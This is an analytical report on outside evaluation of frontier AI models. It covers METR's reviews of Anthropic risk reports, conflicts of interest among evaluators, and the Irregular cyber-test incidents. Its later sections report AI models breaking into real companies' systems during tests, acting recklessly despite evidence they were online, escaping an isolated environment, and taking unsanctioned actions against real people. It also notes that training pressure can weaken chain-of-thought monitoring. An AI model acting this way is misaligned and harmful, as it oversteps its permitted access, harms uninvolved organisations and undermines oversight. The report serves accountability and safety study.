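METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this". Given only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Private material from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, made the conclusion more plausible but did not establish it. METR also relied on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating any dangerous field.

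METR began this review a month after the model's release, and much of that record of public use did not exist when Anthropic made its decisions. Public use can show afterwards that a release was harmless, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to release the model. METR's agreement is therefore better evidence about Opus 4.6 than about Anthropic's judgement. That judgement matters because a company that keeps relying on weak evidence will probably reach a wrong conclusion eventually, even if its earlier ones were correct.

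On 27 April, METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review. The original assessed the report as it stood, while the updated version assumed that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and specify that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding. On that basis, METR removed one significant issue and one minor issue, leaving four significant issues and three minor ones. The corrections would make Anthropic's description of the survey accurate but would not make the survey stronger evidence.

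Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but did not use it, and it redacted nothing. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if the review had never appeared. Responsibility was clearer than in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, because Anthropic had to defend its own written argument and METR stated where that argument failed.

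### Producing evidence and reviewing an argument

Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. AISI generated new facts when it ran OpenAI's models on Zero Energy. In its reviews for Anthropic, METR mainly asks whether the facts support the company's conclusion. Buck thinks that these jobs probably need different skills and that it isn't obvious one organisation should do both.

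An evaluator who gathers facts may miss a capability because of limited access or a poor set-up, while a reviewer may accept an argument because nobody has mentioned the fact that would undermine it. The developer must also make the argument before anyone can review it, so it does more of the judging itself than it would if an outside evaluator supplied the conclusion.

A missing fact undermined another argument in the February report. Anthropic relies on filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later found no clearly concerning misuse, but in August it raised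 its assessment of the February risk from very low to low.

In the February report, Anthropic had not considered those platforms as a source of risk. METR did not review that part of the report, and a reviewer who did could have found the reasoning sound without learning of the gap. To find it, a reviewer would have had to test the filters on every route to the models or ask for a list of places where they did not run.

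METR's May review suggests some value in having the same organization test a model and review the developer's risk report. METR had its own measurements of Opus 4.6, so it could say that Anthropic's conclusion was probably right. A reviewer without such measurements would have had less reason to agree.

### A question that uncovered a mistake

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own, such as corrupting safety research. The argument relied partly on people or software being able to spot bad intentions in the model's chain of thought. Such monitoring becomes less reliable if training penalises a model for writing those intentions down, because the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them.

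METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including several about training that puts pressure on the models' reasoning. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic staff had miscommunicated with each other about how the company trained its models.

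METR also asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers to the list, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR arranged private interviews with staff who had not seen the answers, but held only one before finishing the review. It still had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust.

Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote a parallel review. Anthropic (2025) says that this team, METR and the company's wider technical staff could all read the text redacted from the public version. The company already had the information needed to correct the mistake, but nobody looked for it until an outsider asked.

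### Does outside review improve in-house judgement?

Anthropic's 2025 pilot supports the idea that outside review strengthens a developer's judgement. Anthropic intended the pilot to reveal gaps in its safety strategy and to try out internal and external review. As both sides revised their documents, METR's objections fell from six significant and 17 minor issues to three significant and nine minor ones.

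The March 2026 review of a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 went similarly. METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and sent a draft of its review on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report by 3 March, which led METR to drop two significant and six minor issues. A company that can revise its report in this way within a week still has people who understand the subject, as an "intelligent customer" should.

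Anthropic also told METR that one of its own sabotage experiments had methodological problems, which METR might not have found, and had probably made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

But a developer might also learn to leave errors for the reviewer to find. By early March, METR had told Anthropic that the sabotage report overstated the results of the same staff survey, because five people had changed their answers after a follow-up. METR did not list this among the issues Anthropic's revision had resolved. More than seven weeks later, the risk report still said that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had assumed in March that all five had changed their answers, and learned otherwise only during its second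 review. Anthropic could have found the answer it had missed by rereading 16 responses and five follow-up conversations.

Carelessness or haste would explain this equally well, and Anthropic may have thought the fifth person's meaning was obvious. The February report was also the company's first on automated research, so its flaws can't be evidence that years of outside review had made staff less careful.

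For its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic added a test of whether models can find the root cause of problems its staff had already solved. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the best internal model scored 62.8%, while Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. METR had recommended in March that Anthropic find a more rigorous way to rule out dangerous capabilities than a survey of 16 employees, and the test is a step towards one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before.

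Anthropic also had a Claude model review a draft of the August report's section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue harmful goals of their own. The model had access to internal documents and messages, and wrote that senior staff had argued both for and against raising the risk rating. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair and said two would have deserved more detail had there been more time, but published the report anyway. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review, although Anthropic had given it the power to request one in April. METR reviewed the section on automated research that autumn.

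The August report also disclosed that grading during training had put pressure on the models' reasoning, the same kind of problem that METR's questions had exposed a year earlier. If Anthropic's staff found this case themselves, they may have learned what to look for. The company would still have repeated a known mistake if the problem arose from training done after METR's 2025 review.

First drafts would be the best evidence of whether outside review helps. Anthropic could keep them and record who found each error, how serious it was and whether a similar error had appeared before. If outside review strengthens in-house judgement, first drafts should contain fewer serious errors over time, and internal reviewers should catch more of them before METR does. Sections that METR never reads should improve too. If staff are leaving the checking to METR, the published reports could get better while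 the first drafts stay the same or get worse.

Anthropic could test this more directly by choosing at random which sections to send to METR and telling only some of the writers beforehand. If the writers who expect a review make more errors, they are probably relying on METR to catch them. The size and turnover of the in-house teams would help explain the result, as would a record of how often their objections have delayed a report or changed a rating.

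## Apollo Research and METR: who should pay the evaluator

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports without charging. Apollo Research, which declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6 in the time it had, thinks evaluators should charge. Apollo specialises in studying scheming, in which a model pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate, and it tests models for some of the same developers as METR. Both organisations publish rules on conflicts of interest, but some conflicts remain at each.

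### Apollo's fees and products

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) makes the case for payment. Apollo wants AI evaluation to model itself on larger, established industries, where evaluators earn a fair price. It therefore generally asks clients for "fair market value", at least until the field is mature enough for other arrangements to work. Its published rules are part of a longer internal policy:

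- Apollo does not accept work if the payment depends on the outcome.
- Apart from those contracts, it takes no grants or investments from organisations whose models it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation takes no part in evaluating it.
- Apollo refuses work that would misrepresent its research or results.

The ban on grants matters because a fee pays for a defined piece of work, while a general grant pays salaries and can stop at any time. An evaluator that depended on a developer's grants would have more to lose from offending the developer.

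In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was leaving its host charity and becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it. The investment firm 50Y led a first funding round with nine other investors. The money is helping Apollo build a separate product team, which is starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents. It is offering these first to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, so a developer could buy both an evaluation and a monitoring product from Apollo.

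To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo was the first to hold the seat. The mission director can raise objections but can't win a vote alone. Apollo will add a second mission director if the board grows to six.

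### METR's donations and free tokens

Donations pay for most of METR's work. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several large foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for advanced models. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It promises that if it can't remove a conflict of interest, it will disclose the conflict in the relevant report.

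METR does accept free use of models. Developers give it tokens, the units of text by which they measure and charge for model access, and METR uses a "significant" number of them for evaluations, research and engineering. METR had already acknowledged in *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* that companies gave it compute credits to support its research.

It is hard to object to a developer giving METR free tokens to test the developer's own unreleased model, because nobody else can supply them. Free tokens for METR's general research and engineering are closer to a donation in kind. METR could buy those at the public price, and a developer would then have less to withhold after a harsh report. If METR published what the free tokens would have cost, readers could judge how much money it would have to raise to do without them.

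### What each conflict can distort

Which remedy helps depends on the conflict of interest. Disclosure lets readers know about the conflict, recusal keeps the conflicted person away from the work, and a ban removes the interest itself.

A fee gives the evaluator a reason to please whoever pays it, and evidence from credit ratings and from pollution audits in Gujarat suggests that such payments can change findings. Apollo's rule against payment by outcome prevents the crudest abuse, in which a developer pays only for a reassuring answer, but it can't remove the hope of repeat work. A developer can pay in full for an unwelcome report and hire someone else next time, so an evaluator might choose less demanding tests or softer wording without being asked. Recusal doesn't help because the whole organisation wants the next contract. Banning fees wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the evaluator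 would still depend on the developer for access. Long contracts that the developer can't cancel would help, as would having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator.

An evaluator that sells monitoring software to a developer may hesitate to report that the developer's monitoring failed. It may also exaggerate a danger that its software addresses. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) favour banning AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to companies they evaluate. They point to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law that stops financial auditors from selling certain other services to companies they audit.

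None of Apollo's four published rules covers income from products. If a ban included monitoring tools, Apollo would have to choose, for each developer, between testing its models and selling it software. That seems reasonable, because Apollo could still sell to the much larger number of companies that use AI agents but don't train frontier models. Keeping the product team separate from the researchers is a weaker protection, since the same shareholders own both operations.

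Staff who move between evaluators and developers bring useful knowledge, but an evaluator hoping for a job at a developer may not want to embarrass it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator whose sister works at the company under review. Halfway through the evaluation, she offers him a job there at four times his salary, plus equity. Bak-Coleman uses the example to criticize AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. He argues that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers.

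A permanent ban on former developer staff would probably do more harm than good. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and heavily overlapping with the developers' own staff. It would be more practical to require evaluators to recuse themselves for a fixed period after leaving a developer and to report job talks as soon as they begin.

Friendships between evaluators and AI company employees are harder to regulate. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He adds that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but readers still don't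 know how far to discount its findings. They would have a better idea if METR recused the staff with the closest ties.

Equity is the easiest conflict of interest to deal with. An evaluator who owns shares in a developer gains if the developer's launch goes well, and recusal or a ban on ownership removes the problem. Apollo recuses evaluators who own shares, Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in it, and AEF-1 extends recusal to people whose immediate family holds shares directly. The rules are weaker for evaluators' funders. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 lets donors hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them.

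### Shared funders

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the same few philanthropic, corporate and government funders appear across the field, and that funding is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance. It also noted that developers fund some of their own evaluators.

Comparison with chance is a weak test, because funders don't award grants at random. Those who care about AI risk will naturally support the few groups able to study it. The finding still matters when judging how many evaluators have reached the same conclusion independently. AISI, for instance, tests OpenAI's models and is also one of METR's donors. Nothing suggests that this has changed either organisation's results, but if one large funder loses interest in a risk, several evaluators may stop studying it at the same time.

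Shared funders can also bias evaluators towards finding danger. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. A funder who believes that AI could be catastrophic may prefer evaluators who share that belief, just as a developer may prefer evaluators who don't. Kalkar and colleagues think disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts but find ideological ones harder to identify and contain. Disclosing donors helps a little, but funders with different views would help more because they would pay for tests that current funders don't think are worth running.

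### Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test and attack models, assess their alignment and check safeguards (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation, but that figure does not show the size of any fee.

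*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that the money should come from pooled or government sources, and that it is paying directly because neither exists yet.

Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of the firm's staff on Claude. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation well beyond the evaluation fee. Recusing individuals can't remove that interest, because it belongs to the firm. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, which may not be true of a small evaluator, but the loss could still matter a great deal to Faculty's managers.

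Kalkar and colleagues wrote in November that the partnership would "spin out a full-service evaluation practice" and that tensions over publication already threatened the independence of embedded evaluations. Anthropic's announcement confirms the partnership and its purpose, but the project it describes falls short of a spin-out because an existing Accenture business leads it and many details are still undecided.

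Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". The talks concerned outside evaluators at both companies, so the story is not evidence of a dispute between Anthropic and Accenture. The published record supports the narrower claim that Anthropic kept a right to redact METR's autumn report and used it heavily.

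According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make those evaluators more dependent on a single developer's goodwill.

### Do evaluators mainly serve the developers?

Critics of voluntary evaluation argue that it can leave the public worse off. The developer decides which evaluators get access, so evaluators avoid giving offence. The developer can then mention a respected evaluator when it releases a model, which makes the model look safer than the evidence warrants. Politicians who see outsiders checking the models feel less need to pass a law. These problems are worse when the evaluator is more respected, because its name is more useful to the developer.

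Gyges applies much of this argument to METR. He thinks METR has too few staff to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but those supervisors get their powers from law, and a bank can't remove them. Gyges thinks that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The White House accord that Anthropic signed in September strengthens his argument. Companies that signed it pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues describe the accord as self-regulation that risks devaluing independent evaluation.

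METR accepts part of the criticism. It has warned readers not to treat its tests as formal oversight, and it called early on for evaluators to have formal arrangements and guaranteed access. Anthropic writes that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility" and that embedded evaluators make its accountability easier to verify. The published findings also partly answer the criticism, since a developer that wanted only publicity would not have chosen a review that called its evidence "inadequate".

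The claim that evaluators displace regulation is harder to test, because nobody knows which laws would have passed without them. Illinois enacted mandatory audits of large developers in July 2026, when voluntary testing was already common. Legislators may find it easier to require audits when there is already someone to carry them out, and METR's contract with the European AI Office gives a regulator direct access to some of its expertise. In Washington, however, a voluntary accord came before any binding federal requirement.

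The reply to the objection about publicity is the weakest. METR puts its caveats in its own reports, but a developer can mention the evaluation in a launch announcement that far more people read. Evaluators could reduce this problem by requiring in their contracts that any developer citing their work include a short statement, written by the evaluator, of what it could not test. A boycott would probably achieve less, as Apollo's refusal to assess Claude Opus 4.6 suggests.

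### A pooled fund

Developers could pay for evaluations without choosing who does them. Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that the law would require companies to pay into, with larger contributions from those whose systems need more evaluation. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a professional interest in the field's growth, but their proposal is unusually detailed.

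A designation body would decide which evaluators are qualified. A separately governed administrator would collect the fees and invite qualified evaluators to bid for each job. Each bid would set out the question, the methods and the access needed. A committee with fixed terms and recusal rules would check the bids for quality before comparing prices. It would rotate the work where several evaluators qualified. The developer could object to a choice by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

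The fund would pay the evaluator for reaching agreed stages, such as delivering the evidence, regardless of the findings. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for finding more failures, which would remove a reason to exaggerate. The fund would reserve part of the money for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing schemes, though most of them match the proposal only in part:

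| Scheme | Who pays | How it differs from the proposed fund |
|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (US) | Public companies and broker-dealers, by law | The fees pay for overseeing auditors; companies still hire their own |
| Drug user fees (US) | Drug companies, by law | The fees pay for review by a single government agency |
| "Skilled person" reviews (UK finance) | The firm under review | The firm sometimes appoints the reviewer itself |
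| Oversight Board for Meta's content decisions | Meta, through a trust that began with $130 million | The board relies on Meta to keep topping up the trust |

The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat is a closer test, because it combined central payment with random assignment.

Most of the institutions the fund needs do not exist, including the administrator and the bodies that would certify evaluators. A voluntary version could start sooner, but developers could leave it when they disliked the results. There are also few evaluators, so an administrator might rotate work among the same groups that developers use now, with the same friendships and career paths.

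A single fund could make the concentration of money worse. An evaluator that loses one developer's business today can turn to another developer or a foundation, but one that fell out with the fund's administrator might have no other source of income for this work. Published rules, appeals and outside audits would limit this danger, and philanthropic money could support some evaluators outside the fund. A separate round of bidding for each model could also use up the time for testing, because leading developers release a new one about every two months on average. The administrator could avoid this by approving teams in advance and assigning them when a model is ready.

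Funding would not give the evaluator access to the developer either, so Kalkar and colleagues want the law to require access. An arbitrator would rule on disputed requests, and its rulings would bind both sides. If information were still missing, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer would gain nothing by withholding information.

Under the fund, a developer's own experts would no longer choose a contractor or write its specification, work that helps keep the company's knowledge up to date. But the developer would receive the full findings and have to correct each problem or dispute it with documented reasons, and other evaluators could examine the dispute. To respond adequately, the company would still need staff who understood the tests.

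## Irregular: one contractor's error at four AI developers

A developer that hires an evaluator also relies on the machines the evaluator uses for its tests. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during cyber tests run with Irregular, the security firm that also tested GPT-6 Astra on zero-days. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies on machines isolated from the internet, but the machines were connected to it.

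### From a fictional company to a real one

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of hidden text, the "flag". Developers switch off their usual cyber safeguards for these tests, so the main protection for everyone outside the test is the isolation of the test machines.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the firm usually has about 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. For one scenario, its engineers invented a company whose name matched a real internet domain. Irregular normally checks for such overlaps, but it missed this one, and in a handful of runs models attacked the real site as if it were part of the exercise. Across the incidents, the models mostly used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords and using exposed login details.

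Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of the damage. It describes break-ins at three organisations, each during a different fictional scenario. In the most serious break-in, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 changed a website's database, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

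### Who knew, and when

On 21 July, OpenAI announced a separate incident in which its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, halted all its cyber evaluations the same day, and by 24 July had found the three incidents, spread over six runs.

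Until then, neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection. The first two victims Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

Anthropic's search missed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, as Anthropic reported in September. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as severe.

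The four developers went public over a period of seven weeks:

| Developer | When the break-ins happened | How it learned of them | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026, then from April | Its own search on 23–24 July; the January case in August | 30 July; the January case in September |
| OpenAI | Not given | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Early July | Not given | 5 August |
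| Google | May | Someone told it at the end of July | 18 September |

Accounts differ on who notified whom in late July. Anthropic says it notified Irregular on 27 July, and OpenAI (2026) says Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes an Irregular spokesperson as saying that all "relevant labs were notified in late July". *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four developers, which conflicts with Anthropic's account.

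Irregular most likely learned of the error from its client Anthropic, then checked its records and warned its other clients. Irregular's post supports this, since it says the firm contained the problem "after working with one of our customers". Nothing in the public accounts suggests that OpenAI, Meta or Google found the error independently.

Google didn't announce its incidents when it learned of them. It judged that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google confirmed the incidents in September, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported them.

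Irregular was not forthcoming either. On 7 August, it declined to say whether the problem had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It later said it had already notified every relevant developer by then. In its August post, Irregular said it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly, but Google had not yet done so.

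Contractors usually owe their clients confidentiality, so this reticence isn't surprising. But it let each developer decide whether the public heard about its part in a shared failure. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular never gave a total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

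### Misconfiguration or misunderstanding

Developers described the cause in two ways, which differ in what they imply about who was responsible. "Misconfiguration" suggests that both sides had agreed to isolate the machines and Irregular set them up wrongly, while "misunderstanding" suggests that they had never properly agreed on the set-up.

*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed the company's contractor for "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a similar explanation at a Bloomberg conference on 3 November. According to EconoTimes, he said that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests, that Irregular fixed the problem the same day, and that the firm had been under time pressure. The quick repair is little evidence of the quality of Irregular's checks,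 because the fault had gone undetected for months.

Anthropic used both words. Other evidence also suggests a misunderstanding. A source told Axios that Irregular and the developers were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how each side expected the tests to run. Irregular says that controlled internet access is sometimes essential for a realistic test, and it now plans to document each exercise's set-up with its customers "to prevent future misunderstandings".

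Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines in the test environment Irregular built were connected to the internet. Apparently nobody compared the prompt with the machines.

Anthropic wrote that it was "approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone". This commits it to making the fixes without quite accepting blame, and it also listed precautions both companies could have taken. Anthropic's answer is still better than Meta's, because a developer chooses its contractor and decides to hand over a model without safeguards. In August, a US senator questioned Meta's own containment, monitoring, and process for authorising tests with reduced safeguards (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

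Irregular can't be responsible for all of what happened, because Anthropic trained the models that misused the internet connection Irregular left open. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, but by September it had concluded that its models had disregarded considerable evidence that they were on the real internet and had acted recklessly. Google has taken a milder view of Gemini's behaviour. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google did not consider it misalignment, and that Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies.

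METR may be able to say more about who was at fault. Its agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents and gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it.

The organisations whose systems the models entered had no part in any of these arrangements. Drug trials have formal rules for dividing duties between a sponsor and its contractors, but AI developers and their evaluators mostly settle this in private contracts. The Record reported in August that neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had informed regulators.

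### The check that nobody made

The facts fit the explanation that each company assumed the other had checked the connection, though neither has said so. Anthropic could reasonably have expected the test environment to be isolated because Irregular ran it, and Irregular could reasonably have thought its client was happy with the set-up because Anthropic supplied the model and the prompt. When two organisations could each make a check, both may skip it unless the contract assigns it to one of them.

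Reading transcripts afterwards was unlikely to reveal the problem. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample, and the first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have about a 6% chance of including at least one of those six (1 − 0.99^6 ≈ 0.06), and a 10% sample would still miss all six more than half the time. Irregular adds that the models usually went wrong late in a run, often after hundreds of steps, and that logs of hacking tests normally contain a lot of suspicious activity.

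Testing the connection would have been much easier, because trying to load an outside web page from one of the affected machines should have revealed the fault immediately. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called such precautions "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

Anthropic had people who could have made this check. In the spring, it had reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". When its staff did look for break-ins, they found three within two days.

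Anthropic's staff still had the necessary skills but had not applied them to a contractor's machines. That should be easier to fix than the loss of expertise that critics of outsourcing fear, because the company needs to widen its checks rather than rebuild a team.

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents, and resumed them once it had new rules for outside testers. It has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these practices:

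- Run tests without internet access by default, and verify the isolation before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape under close human supervision before the real test begins.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution, since a model that can't reach its target may look for another.
- Tell the model what it may and may not do, instead of telling it what the environment is like. "You should not access the internet" still works as an instruction if the connection is open by mistake.
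- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes outside the agreed limits.

These rules would probably have prevented the incidents or stopped them early. But Anthropic's published version does not say who must verify the isolation before each evaluation, or whether anyone at Anthropic will check the result. The contracts may be clearer. If they aren't, the two companies could repeat the mistake despite these rules. It would be safer if the contractor tried to reach the internet from each type of test machine and recorded that the attempt failed, and a named person at the developer approved the record before the test started.

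Extra checks take time, and outside evaluators are already short of it. A firm with 48 hours to deliver its results will be tempted to skip any step that rarely finds anything. The developer sets or agrees to the deadline, so it shares the blame if the contractor has no time to check its equipment.

### One supplier for many developers

Irregular says that one issue, arising from a single evaluation scenario, caused the incidents at all four developers. It called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

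This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. All of the break-ins needed the open connection, but the overlapping company name explains only some of them, so a better check on names would have left much of the problem in place. But if Irregular is right about the shared cause, relying on a common supplier looks riskier, since one mistake affected four competing companies.

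Irregular says in a product description that its evaluation platform serves "multiple top frontier labs". Sharing a supplier has advantages. Few firms can build realistic cyber exercises, and results from the same test are easier to compare between models. Developers can also learn from one another's discoveries. Irregular warned OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. If the four developers had used separate suppliers, each might have had to find a similar error alone.

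These advantages depend on the supplier telling all its clients about a fault, and the wider field needs to hear about it too. Irregular has promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely, but as of 3 November it had no publication date. Semafor's source says the firm has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

SecureBio, the non-profit that tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, has a similar position in biology. Its best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, which compares models with human experts. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in system cards or risk frameworks. SecureBio licenses evaluations to several leading developers. It also has a research contract with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the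 US government's AI testing body, and takes part in a contract to supply biological tests to the European AI Office.

There is no sign that SecureBio has made an error like Irregular's, but a flaw in one of its tests could be harder to find. A break-in leaves a victim and a network log. If a biology test measured the wrong skills, every developer using it could underestimate the danger, and their results would agree. Someone who didn't know the results had a common source might take that agreement as strong evidence that they were right. Mueller and Donoughe themselves call it an open question how scores on such tests translate into real-world risk.

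SecureBio has also given developers lists of dangerous biological topics to remove from their training data. If it overlooked a dangerous topic when writing those lists, it might also overlook that topic when designing its tests, which then would not reveal the gap in the filtering.

Developers could reduce this risk while still using SecureBio's tests. Each could keep a smaller set of its own, written by people who had not worked on SecureBio's, and investigate whenever the two sets gave conflicting results. That would cost much less than duplicating all of SecureBio's work, and it would give the developer's biologists regular practice in judging what a test measures.

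### Failures without a contractor

Bringing all the tests in-house would not have prevented these problems. The Hugging Face incident happened in OpenAI's own testing, and the escape was more sophisticated than anything in Irregular's exercises. Anthropic's models had used a connection that was already open, while OpenAI's exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated environment. METR reviewed the Hugging Face incident too, and OpenAI has already published the review, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

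A government evaluator, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had a comparable incident in a cyber evaluation that began on 25 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute had deliberately given the models internet access to match the conditions a real attacker would have. It named some systems as off limits but did not tell the models how they could use the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that models went beyond their task in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

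AISI noticed much sooner than Irregular and its clients had. On 28 July, its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Irregular and its clients, because misbehaviour is far easier to spot in 8% of runs than in one run out of 23,500. But AISI was monitoring its network for unexpected traffic, which doesn't require anyone to read thousands of transcripts.

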